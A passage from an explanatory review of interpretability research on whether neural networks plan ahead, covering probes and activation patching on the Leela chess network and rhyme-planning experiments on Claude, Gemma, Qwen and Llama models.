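Here h_y is the hidden state at square y, and the sum runs over all 64 squares z. The matrices U and V each turn a vector of 768 numbers into a vector of 32, and the dot product measures how well the two shorter vectors match. Training sets U, V and the constant c. The score is called bilinear because, apart from the constant, it is linear in each hidden state when the other is fixed.

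In the example, t₁ is g6. The probe compares the hidden state at g6 with the one at each square on the board, and should give h4 the highest score. A separate probe of the same form predicts the square the rook leaves. It has its own matrices, U′ and V′, and uses the hidden state at t₃ instead of t₁.

Jenner and colleagues give the probe the first move's target square, t₁, because the best third move depends on the first. The rook move is the best continuation after the knight goes to g6, but another first move could call for a different one. L12H12 also tends to connect the target squares of the first and third moves, so a probe with the same structure can check whether that connection identifies the third move. Leela computes t₁ itself, since its output contains the first move. But that output comes at the end of the pass, so a probe on an early layer receives information that the network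 may not have computed yet.

They trained a probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the third move's target mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached only 15%. Both probes received t₁, so knowing the first move cannot explain the gap. Randomly guessing one of the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the first move and the untrained hidden states together help the probe somewhat.

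Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which a weak network gave the third move a probability of no more than 10%, even when that move was the next one to play. The rook move was therefore hard for a small network to find even after Black's capture, yet a simple probe could predict its target square from Leela's hidden states before White had moved the knight. Comparing the weak network with the probe is not quite fair, because the weak network had no special training on these puzzles. A better baseline would be a small network given the board and t₁ and trained on the same labels as the probe, but Jenner and colleagues don't report one.

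### Why the probe is not enough

The probe's 92% accuracy supports only the weakest of the three claims, that Leela's hidden states encode the later move. Jenner told Filan that if the probe were the only evidence, he "would be pretty worried about any actual mechanistic claims".

The interventions, by contrast, show that changing the network at particular places alters its choice, but connecting those places with a future move takes some interpretation. The probe helps because its target is a later move. Jenner and colleagues therefore base their claim on three findings together: the network's choice depends on the hidden state at h4, one head often carries information from h4 to g6, and a probe built like that head can identify h4 as the rook's destination.

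The three kinds of evidence are not fully independent, since they come from the same set of puzzles and the probe's design is based on the results for L12H12. They also don't show that the head uses the information that the probe decodes. Jenner said that removing the probe's direction from the hidden states often made Leela play worse, but that random changes had effects of a similar size. He and his colleagues had no result in which adding a vector from the probe changed Leela's move.

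Jenner and colleagues say a network looks ahead if it represents specific moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move. It could do this by starting from the checkmate on h4 and working back to the knight move that has to come first, or by starting with the knight move and evaluating what could follow. The researchers distinguish both methods from search, in which the network would compare several lines of play, and their experiments follow only one line in each puzzle.

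Jenner described to Filan an informal test on a few puzzles in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. Intervening on one of the moves left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, but intervening on both lowered the estimate by more than the sum of the separate effects. This is what we would expect if the network represented both moves and needed only one of them to work. The team found it difficult to collect enough suitable puzzles automatically and never turned the test into a full experiment.

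## How far does the evidence from Leela reach?

Jenner and colleagues ran their experiments on about 2.5% of the puzzles they started with. In each of these, Leela finds the winning line, a much weaker network misses it, and the opponent has one obvious reply. Even if the results are correct, we may learn little from them about how Leela chooses most of its moves.

### A sample full of sacrifices

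Jenner and colleagues had good reasons to be selective. They point out that even human players judge many positions without working through the moves, so a random sample might contain little look-ahead. They measured difficulty with the weak network instead of Lichess ratings, because those ratings come from human attempts and may reflect human quirks. They chose the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to the later results.

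But the filter changed the mix of positions. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, capturing the piece that just moved, as Black's pawn does when the knight arrives on g6. The share was 47% before filtering. These percentages imply that the filter kept about 4.4% of such puzzles and only 0.8% of the others. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices are especially hard for the weak network, so more of them pass the filter.

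The effects are generally much smaller in the puzzles where the reply lands on a different square, and one of them reverses. In these puzzles, removing the single entry in attention head L12H12 that links the third move's target square to the first's has less effect than removing the head's other 4,095 entries. The head may have a different function in these positions, though apparently a less important one, since patching its whole output also has much less effect.

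The first two moves sometimes share a target square, which could also have misled the researchers about which move the head serves. To check, they took the puzzles where the squares differ and cut the link from the third move's square to the square of the opponent's reply. This had even less effect than cutting the link to the first move's square, so the head seems to serve the first move.

The best evidence for a specific route inside the network therefore comes from positions where the opponent captures the piece that just moved. Only about 3,800 puzzles in the sample are of any other kind. The weak network could solve most of the puzzles that the filter removed. Leela might look ahead in those too, or it might rely on the same simple patterns as the weak network.

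The filter also contributes to the probe's 92% accuracy, because it removes many positions in which the third move would be impossible to predict.

### A threat on the present board

Another possible reading of the results is that Leela only detects a threat on the present board, namely that a rook on h4 would give checkmate if the pawn left h7. On this reading, Leela never represents the position after Black's capture.

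This would still take a fair amount of computation. The heads that follow rook moves could connect d4 with h4, and h4 with the squares leading up to the king. The network could then store at h4 that a rook there would be deadly if the pawn were gone, and at g6 that a knight there would force this same pawn to capture. L12H12 would combine the two facts, which would raise the score of the knight move. The network would never need to represent a board without a pawn on h7.

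Most of the original findings fit this account. It explains why the hidden state at h4 matters, why information travels from h4 to g6, and why the first move depends on what a rook could do from h4. On the altered board, a piece on h6 blocks the h-file and removes the threat, so patching in the hidden state from that board should make the knight move look worse. The probe could succeed by finding the most serious threat that a piece on g6 would release. A network that detects threats also doesn't need to represent the opponent's reply as a separate event, which explains why patching the squares of that move has so little effect.

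The threat reading is harder to defend when the third move is impossible on the present board. In the example, White could legally play the rook to h4 straight away. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz repeated and extended the experiments. He compared puzzles in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, grouping them by the squares the pieces start from. In one group, the third move lands on the square that the first piece left. The player's own piece stands there before the first move, so no other piece of that player can move to it yet.

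The effect of patching did not differ significantly in this group. Cruz ran the comparison only to test whether starting squares matter, and does not discuss threats. But the result means that the threat would have to depend on two changes: the player's own piece moving away and a defender being removed. We could still call this a threat on the present board, but it comes close to describing the board two moves later.

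The two readings may not disagree about whether Leela looks ahead. "A rook on h4 would give checkmate if the pawn left" already describes a possible later move. If Leela represents that particular rook move, and the representation makes Leela more likely to play the knight move, this arguably meets Jenner and colleagues' definition of look-ahead. The dispute would then be about how Leela arrives at the representation.

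The readings make different predictions about unfamiliar combinations and alternative first moves. A network that can work out consequences step by step should handle combinations unlike any in its training, while one that relies on stored threat patterns should fail on them. The threat at h4 is there whatever White plays first, but the best third move may change with the first. Jenner and colleagues' probe takes the first move's target square as an input, so researchers could give it a different first move and check whether it predicts the best continuation after that one. The 92% accuracy comes only from correct first moves, and a detector of standing threats might do just as well on those.

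### Five and seven moves ahead

Longer lines are a harder test for the threat reading, because the network would need to recognise threats that depend on several captures in a row. Cruz looked for effects of the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. For the fifth move, he reused Jenner and colleagues' puzzles. For the seventh, he collected about 2,200 new puzzles with a looser filter that did not require the opponent to have an obvious reply.

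Cruz's probes became less accurate the further ahead the move was. In one group of seven-move puzzles, the probe for the seventh move was only slightly more accurate than the same probe on a randomly initialised network. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most groups. He describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead, but says this seems to be near its limit. The evidence for the fifth move is considerably stronger.

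How much a future square matters depends on where the two moves before it land. Cruz labels the squares with letters and repeats a letter when two moves land on the same square:

| Pattern | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
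| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The knight sacrifice on g6 is an example of AAC. The ordering is the same for the first to third moves and the third to fifth. For the fifth to seventh moves, AAC and ABC have about the same effect, and ACC still has the weakest.

Cruz concludes that the network probably uses similar mechanisms at different distances. L12H12 gives this some support. In certain five-move puzzles, it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's, and in a few groups of seven-move puzzles it does the same from the seventh, though more weakly. But there are exceptions. When the first three moves land on different squares, the fourth lands where the third did, and the fifth goes somewhere new, the pattern predicts that the head will draw mainly on the fifth move's square, but it draws on the third's instead.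 Cruz also derived the pattern from the same results he uses to support it, so it still needs a test on new data.

The weak effect for ACC fits the threat reading. In these lines the player captures a piece that has only just arrived on its square, so the present board has no target there. The effect might also be weak because recapturing a piece is routine and needs little computation. The strong effects for the fifth move are harder to explain with the threat reading. The largest is in puzzles where the player gives up pieces on two different squares and then moves to a third. To handle these with stored patterns, the network would need patterns that cover two captures by the opponent. The number of possible patterns grows quickly with each extra move, whereas the network needs to learn a reusable mechanism only once.

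Cruz's results also show that the known mechanism is incomplete. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it does not. In three-move puzzles where all the squares differ, or where the player captures the piece the opponent has just moved, patching any single head has little effect. Leela solves these puzzles too, but nobody has identified a comparable route for the information.

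The gap in the evidence is even clearer for the opponent's moves. When an opponent's reply landed on a square that no other move landed on, it had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice in any group. In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, probes found the squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, so Leela encodes these moves, but there is no causal evidence that it uses them. Cruz suggests that the network may use them indirectly, and patching one square at a time can miss information spread over several.

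In the same puzzles, the probe predicted the opponent's fourth move less accurately than the player's fifth. This is surprising if Leela works through a line one move at a time, because the fifth move is an answer to the fourth. But the same fifth move may work against several fourth moves, and the filter ensured only that the second move was predictable. The moves a probe predicts most accurately also may not be the ones the network computes first.

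### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle. To find out whether Leela represents alternatives, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and gave a high probability to one continuation of each. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and he excluded checkmates because the network seems to process them differently. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions, and the groups he reports contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

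Patching the square of the first move in one line (B) made Leela more likely to play the other line (A), and patching the square of B's third move often did the same. Patching the squares of A's moves had the corresponding effects on B. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves.

Part of the result follows from the fact that move probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose Leela gives A and B 45% each and all other moves 10% together. If patching lowers only B's score, by 1, then B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%. The log odds of A go up by 0.73 although A's score has not changed. So the rise in A does not show that Leela compared the two continuations. The more informative finding is that B's first move depends on the square of B's third move, even when A is about as likely. This extends the original result from one line to two.

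When both lines followed the AAC pattern, L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant transfer between them. The network may therefore process the two lines in parallel, with neither affecting the other until it turns its scores into probabilities. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also report that Leela reasons in parallel. They approximate its attention and MLP parts with sparse replacement layers, trace the tactical considerations behind a move and test them with interventions. They find the parallel behaviour consistent with the design of its output step, which scores every move at once.

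Cruz acknowledges that he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. More patching of the same kind is unlikely to settle this, because patching shows where the network holds information that affects its output, but not how it computed that information. His strongest contribution is to narrow down the possible patterns, which would have to work at several distances, cover moves that are not yet legal and apply to two lines in the same position.

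### Solved in the middle, wrong at the end

In all the puzzles so far, Leela gave the correct first move a high probability or came close to doing so. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles where Leela plays the wrong move even though the right one ranks first at some point inside the network.

They found these puzzles with the logit lens, which switches off what the attention and MLP parts add after a chosen layer and lets the network's usual output step turn the result into move probabilities. Unlike a probe, it has no trained parameters of its own, so it cannot have learned to solve chess puzzles. Applying it at each layer produces a series of chess players. In a tournament between them, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 1,117 after twelve layers, and then to 2,268 after the last three.

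Sandmann and colleagues applied a filter like Jenner and colleagues' to the same puzzle collection. They found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and 8,648 "forgotten" ones, where the correct first move is the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the output. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when it reaches the position for that move. Leela could therefore finish these combinations correctly if somebody else played the first move.

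In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases Leela instead plays a quiet move, which neither captures nor gives check. Almost half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those take the player only two turns.

A correct move at an intermediate layer could be luck. The early layers tend to favour captures, so they sometimes favour a winning sacrifice simply because it captures a piece. In one puzzle, the solution is a queen sacrifice that captures on b1. The first layer gives this move a probability of 63%, before the network has had much chance to compute what follows. The probability is still 57% at the second-to-last layer, but in the output it is 36.0%, just below a pawn move at 36.1%.

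Luck is a poor explanation for many of the other puzzles, because in 63.4% of them the correct move is still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final MLP can have displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the tests for look-ahead. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move, and so did removing the one entry in L12H12. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing that entry cut the probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

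They then asked how often the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at the second-to-last layer and patching the third move's square has a clear effect. When they removed the L12H12 entry, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed the head's other 4,095 entries instead. When they also removed the matching entry in another head, L13H3, along with the L12H12 entry, the figure rose to 44.4%.

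These percentages are lower bounds, because information can also reach the first move's square by other routes. But more than half of the cases remain unexplained, even among puzzles chosen for signs of look-ahead. The results support the claim that look-ahead helps produce many of the intermediate solutions, without showing that it produced all 8,648.

Sandmann and colleagues go further and say that the model computes the correct solution but does not use it. This is less certain given the network's second output, which estimates the chances of winning. On forgotten puzzles, it gives an average of 21.6% for a win and 36.3% for a loss. The estimate for a win rises to 75.6% only after the correct move is on the board. In the queen sacrifice puzzle, it rises from 8.3% to 99.3%. If the network had fully worked out a win, we might expect this estimate to be high before the move.

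The researchers' explanation is that the estimate reflects how the game would go if Leela played it, and Leela would probably not find the winning move. To check this, they averaged the winning chances after each legal move, weighted by how likely Leela was to play it. The result was 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. Leela's move probabilities and win estimates are therefore consistent, but they would also be consistent if the network had never recognised the win. "Solved" at an intermediate layer is therefore best understood as ranking the right move first, without necessarily recognising that it wins.

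### Why Leela plays a different move

Something in the last layers must favour the quiet alternatives. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, meaning moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They measured it with hand-written scores from an older version of the chess program Stockfish. For each score c, they computed

preference for c = Σ p(m) · [c(board after m) − c(present board)]

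where p(m) is the probability of move m and the sum covers all legal moves. A positive value means that the network's move choices tend to increase the score. The early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and creating threats, while the later ones gave more weight to safety.

They tested whether this preference causes the errors by steering the network against it. They used positions from ordinary games to find the average direction in the hidden states that increases a given preference, then shifted the hidden states the opposite way. The best setting gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats and was applied just before the final layer. With it, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved.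 Shifting the hidden states in random directions had much less effect.

The steering result is good evidence that caution in the late layers keeps Leela from the right answer, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers solutions found by look-ahead. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved before. Together with the other figures, this implies that somewhat under half of the 519 gains came from puzzles with no hidden solution to recover. Steering makes the network favor riskier moves, which tend to be correct in puzzles because so many of them require a sacrifice. A more direct test would be to remove the L12H12 entry in the steered network and see whether it still finds the move.

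The training objective does not seem to cause the forgetting. Leela learns to match the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and the network learns to predict this distribution of visits. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the probabilities at the second-to-last layer were closer to this target than the final probabilities. Training on these positions would have pushed Leela towards the solution, but they probably never came up, and the network probably applied a habit that works well in ordinary games.

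The full engine usually recovers, because its search tries the sacrifice and evaluates the resulting position. The network alone cannot recover this way. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in the other Leela networks they examined, which differ in size and age, but they ran the causal tests on only one network.

Look-ahead can influence Leela's choice of move without deciding it. In the mate in two, information about the third move raises the probability of the correct first move from 1.0% to 5.8%, but Leela still plays a different move. Jenner and colleagues could not have seen this because they kept only puzzles where Leela chooses the correct move. Their interventions show that look-ahead contributes to Leela's choices in those puzzles, but not how often it determines the move when other considerations favor a different one.

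It also complicates the use of probes to predict behaviour. To read the third move in a forgotten puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues had to give the probe the correct first move, since Leela does not choose it. The probe's success suggests that the network can represent the continuation of a line it rejects, so a later move may be decodable and have a causal effect but never be played.

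## Do language models choose words to suit a later rhyme?

Rhyming couplets are a good place to look for planning in a language model. The end of the first line limits the last word of the second to a small set before the model starts the second line. The model then writes several words that don't have to rhyme before it reaches the one that does. Ma and Rui found in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) that the rhyme word comes eight tokens after the line break on average.

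We can distinguish planning from improvisation by changing the rhyme that a model needs and checking whether the earlier words in the line change too. They should change if the model planned the line, but only the ending should change if it improvised.

Rhyme is an imperfect test of planning because the first line stays in the text. The model can attend to it at every step, so it doesn't need to store the rhyme anywhere else. Probe results are ambiguous here, as in the "Los Angeles" example. If a probe predicts "night" from a hidden state, that state may contain only the word "fright", and the probe may have learned which words rhyme with it.

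### Candidate rhymes at the line break

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme with features for the meaning at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

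Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works with features, and many of its 30 million features represent a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features increased the activity of which others on the way to the output.

The trace for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line began. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for words with a similar ending. These activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit".

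This trace describes the transcoder rather than Claude itself, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude. They steered against the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and towards a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. So in this poem, what the model represents at the line break affects a word it writes much later.

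The researchers drew a second graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line without "like": "His hunger was a powerful habit". A representation of the last word therefore affected an earlier word, which is the kind of evidence that a claim of planning needs.

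Lindsey and colleagues also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This figure presumably covers 50 lines, two for each poem, because 70% of 25 is not a whole number. With so few lines, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

One of these poems begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Claude originally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The words "meadow" and "path" set up the new endings. Other lines are less natural, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One line with "rabbit" injected ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

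The 70% figure covers only last words. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often the earlier words changed to suit the ending, so the evidence for this is limited to individual examples, though they are persuasive.

They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words. The transcoder reproduces the model imperfectly, and the method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why a later position attends to the line break. Across all the behaviours they studied, they say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists and make no claim about how common it is.

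### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat these experiments on Claude, and training a transcoder for another model takes a lot of compute. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore developed a test that needs less and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

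Like Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues looked for both a representation of the later word and an effect of that representation on the words before it. They did so by steering models from one rhyme family, such as words that rhyme with "sing", to another, such as words that rhyme with "light". For each family, they averaged the hidden states at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, over 85 first lines. They then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at that token alone. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and token where steering worked best, so their results show the strongest effect they could find.

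In one example, the first line is "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations differ right after "above", several words before the rhyme.

In all but a few of the weakest rhymers, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the original one. But this success rate alone doesn't show planning. Suppose a model chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, using the hidden state at "wing". If steering has made that state resemble the one at a word like "night", the model will end the line with "light" without having planned it.

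The measures of the intermediate words are therefore more important. For one of them, Maar and colleagues took a second line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted its last word and the whole first line, which ended in "brick", and had the model complete what was left. The model's input no longer contains "brick", so if it still writes "trick", or another word with that sound, more often than chance, the words "enduring every" must already make that sound more likely.

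All 23 models beat chance on this measure without any steering. Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often the models produced words from the other rhyme families. Lines that a model wrote under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to their original rhyme. Steering evidently changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyming word itself.

Another measure compares the model's predictions at each word of the second line, with and without steering. The text is the same in both cases, and only the probabilities differ. Maar and colleagues counted the positions where the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded 1:

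KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of word w in the two runs. With natural logarithms, a choice between two words passes this threshold if steering raises the probability of one word from 20% to 90%, but not if the probability rises only to 80%. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally passed the threshold at more positions.

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads that draw on the end of the first line throughout the second. In four couplets, replacing only these heads' outputs with those from the steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preference between two continuations. But the heads made a significant difference at only a few positions, usually towards the end of the line, so the rhyme may guide the last few words much more than the opening ones.

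### Is planning universal?

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present even in models with 1 billion parameters. But they tested only four model families, all transformers, and the effects were weaker in the smaller models. More seriously, a model might be able to produce these effects without planning.

A model could score above chance on the measure that deletes the first line without choosing any word for the sake of the rhyme. If a first line ends in "night", the couplet is probably about darkness, stars or the moon. The second line will tend to stay on this subject, so a model that sees only the second line may complete it with "light" or "bright" because those words fit the subject.

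This explanation fits the steered version less well, because the first line is still about a bird's wing and the steering vector averages over many lines on different subjects. But several words that rhyme with "light" concern light and dark, so an average over lines that end in them may keep some of that meaning. A stricter control would be to steer with lines on the same subject whose last words don't rhyme, and check that the model's second lines no longer lead to the target sound.

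These models also seem to represent something less specific in advance than the "rabbit" in Claude. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models from one word to another within a rhyme family, from "night" to "light" or the reverse. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering towards a whole rhyme family. A rhyme family still narrows down the later word, and may count as a concept under Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. But the first line already supplies the sound, whereas Claude had to select the word "rabbit" itself.

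The effect also appears in a different place than in Claude. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In the lower layers, a hidden state at the last word mostly reflects the word itself, so changing it is close to editing the prompt. If a model then writes a line that suits the new word, this shows that the rhyme influences the line, but not that the model chose an ending before starting the line.

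### Readable at the line break, used elsewhere

Ma and Rui distinguished what a hidden state contains from what the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained linear probes on its completions of 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, then tested the probes on 200 more.

In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme much better than probes at the words that followed. Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text, where predicting the token eight positions ahead worked no better than guessing from word frequency. The difference is some evidence that models encode something special for couplets, but it may also arise because a couplet nearly determines its rhyme word in advance, which ordinary text seldom does for a word eight tokens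 ahead. A better baseline would predict the rhyme from the identity of the first line's last word alone, but Ma and Rui don't report one.

Probes at the line break outperformed probes at the first word of the second line by a wider margin in larger models. In Gemma 3, the largest gap rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken alone, these results would suggest that large models generally plan the rhyme at the line break.

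Ma and Rui reached a different conclusion with activation patching. They used five pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied hidden states from one prompt into a run on the other and counted how often the finished line took the rhyme of the prompt they had copied from. The table shows the results of replacing the hidden states at one token in all layers at once. Each figure is based on 100 completions.

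| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made substantial use of the rhyme information at the line break. Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time and found that control of the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Patching the last word was very effective in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply at that point. The effect of patching the line break rose there and peaked at 63% in layer 33. That peak is based on only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

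This is what we would expect if the model copies the rhyme to the line break around layer 30, then uses the copy when writing the second line. Patching the last word after layer 30 would be too late to change the copy. Patching the line break before layer 30 would do little because the original rhyme would still be copied there afterwards.

Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Changing any one head had no measurable effect, and changing the three that attended most strongly to the last word had almost none. When they changed only the information that travels from the last word through all five heads to the line break, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state in the best layer. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

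Steering gave the same pattern as patching in the three largest models, and this result agrees with Maar and colleagues' results for the line break. So the two groups largely agree about what happens inside these models but disagree about what to call it. Maar and colleagues count the hidden state at the last word as a representation of the planned rhyme, while Ma and Rui say a model that relies on that state is conditioning on the rhyme word.

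A later correction to another study supports Ma and Rui's caution. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported that two small open models had a planning site like the one in Claude. In July 2026 he added a note explaining that the effective position is the last token of the prompt, and that the line break has no causal effect in these models. In his example, the model's next word is the rhyme itself, so raising the probability of a word at that point is little evidence of planning.

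### "Fright" in Llama-3.1-70B

Llama-3.1-70B is the clearest case of a model that does not use information about a future token at the position where a probe can decode it. For example, given the prompt "She felt a sudden sense of fright", followed by a line break and the words "and hoped that", the model might finish with "dawn would end the night". A probe at the line break can often predict a rhyming word like "night", and does so much better than probes at later words.

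Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the line break with the one from the prompt that ends in "fear". If the second line's rhyme depended on that state, the line should then end in a word such as "appear". Across their five pairs, the rate of such endings was close to zero whichever layer they patched.

Patching a single layer at the line break may not remove the original rhyme, because a later layer could copy "fright" again from the end of the first line. Patching all 80 layers at once prevents this, since the line break then carries only what the model computed for "fear". Only 2 of 100 completions rhymed with "fear" after this change. Patching all layers at the last word instead produced the new rhyme in 75 of 100, so this kind of patching can change the model's rhyme.

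The rhyme is therefore decodable at the line break, but the model doesn't rely on the line break for the rhyme while "fright" is available. The line break could still serve as a backup. To test this, researchers would have to stop later positions from attending to "fright" and see whether the model could still rhyme.

The line break could hold information that the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may attend strongly to the last word and accumulate information about it, which a probe could decode even if no later position used it. The shared weights that Rofin and colleagues studied could also explain this, since a circuit that is useful at other positions may also run at the line break.

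The hidden state at the line break also produces the first word of the second line, and the coming rhyme could influence that word. The experiment doesn't test this, because Ma and Rui include the line's opening words in the prompt, in this case "and hoped that", and measure only the rhyme at the end.

The results also don't show that Llama-3.1-70B improvises. Without storing a plan at the line break, the model could plan afresh at each word of the second line by looking back at "fright", working out a suitable ending and choosing the next word to fit. Maar and colleagues' tests on smaller Llama models are compatible with this, because the intermediate words in those tests do seem to depend on the rhyme.

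### Would a model do this without steering?

When Lindsey and colleagues inject "green" after a line that ends in "light", Claude writes a line about a meadow that doesn't rhyme. This shows that Claude can write towards a word if the line break holds a strong representation of it. But Claude might not do so in an ordinary couplet, where no one has injected one. Ma and Rui raise the same doubt about their own results for Gemma-3-27B, since the line break might influence the rhyme only when a researcher has inserted a different rhyme there.

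Injection alone cannot answer this objection. The suppression experiment is stronger evidence because Claude had activated the "rabbit" features by itself. If they had no role in the ordinary line, removing them should have made no difference, yet both "like" and "rabbit" disappeared. However, Lindsey and colleagues steered against the features rather than just removing them, which could push the model away from rabbits and phrases that suit them even if the features had done little before. Setting the features to zero would be a cleaner test.

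The test in which Maar and colleagues delete the first line is a stronger reply in one respect, because it needs no intervention. The models wrote the lines normally, and the lines led to the right rhyme more often than chance in all 23 cases, though a shared subject could explain part of the effect. The two replies complement each other because suppression links an internal representation to an earlier word in a few poems, while the deletion test shows that ordinary lines tend to lead to their rhymes in many models.

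Some evidence also suggests that the line break holds more than a record of the preceding word. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with this rhyme, it was also active at the line break after the first line, but not at the one after the second. Both line breaks follow a word with the same sound, so a feature that only recorded that sound should be active at both. The feature seems to be active at the line break only when the model still has a rhyme to write. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at line breaks, and steering at line breaks didn't work in that model.

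Maar and colleagues also blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to the end of the first line, without inserting a different rhyme. When they blocked attention to both the last word and the line break, the model could no longer rhyme well. When they blocked only one, it still rhymed well, but its lines led to the rhyme less reliably than when they blocked neither.

This qualifies Ma and Rui's result for the same model. When the line break and the last word carry different rhymes, the model usually follows the line break. In an ordinary couplet they carry the same rhyme, so the model can use the last word when the line break is blocked. The lines then lead to their rhymes slightly less well, which suggests that the model normally uses both. This loss could also be a side effect of the blocking, since a line break carries other information that later words may need, such as that a new line has begun.

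Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead in couplets, which is a reason not to generalise from Claude or the largest Gemma model. Even for Claude, nobody has published how often the earlier words in ordinary couplets depend on the planned rhyme. Researchers could measure this by setting the planned-word features to zero at the line break in a random sample of poems and comparing the new lines with those produced after removing other features of similar strength.

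## Is planning found outside rhyme, and does it grow with model size?

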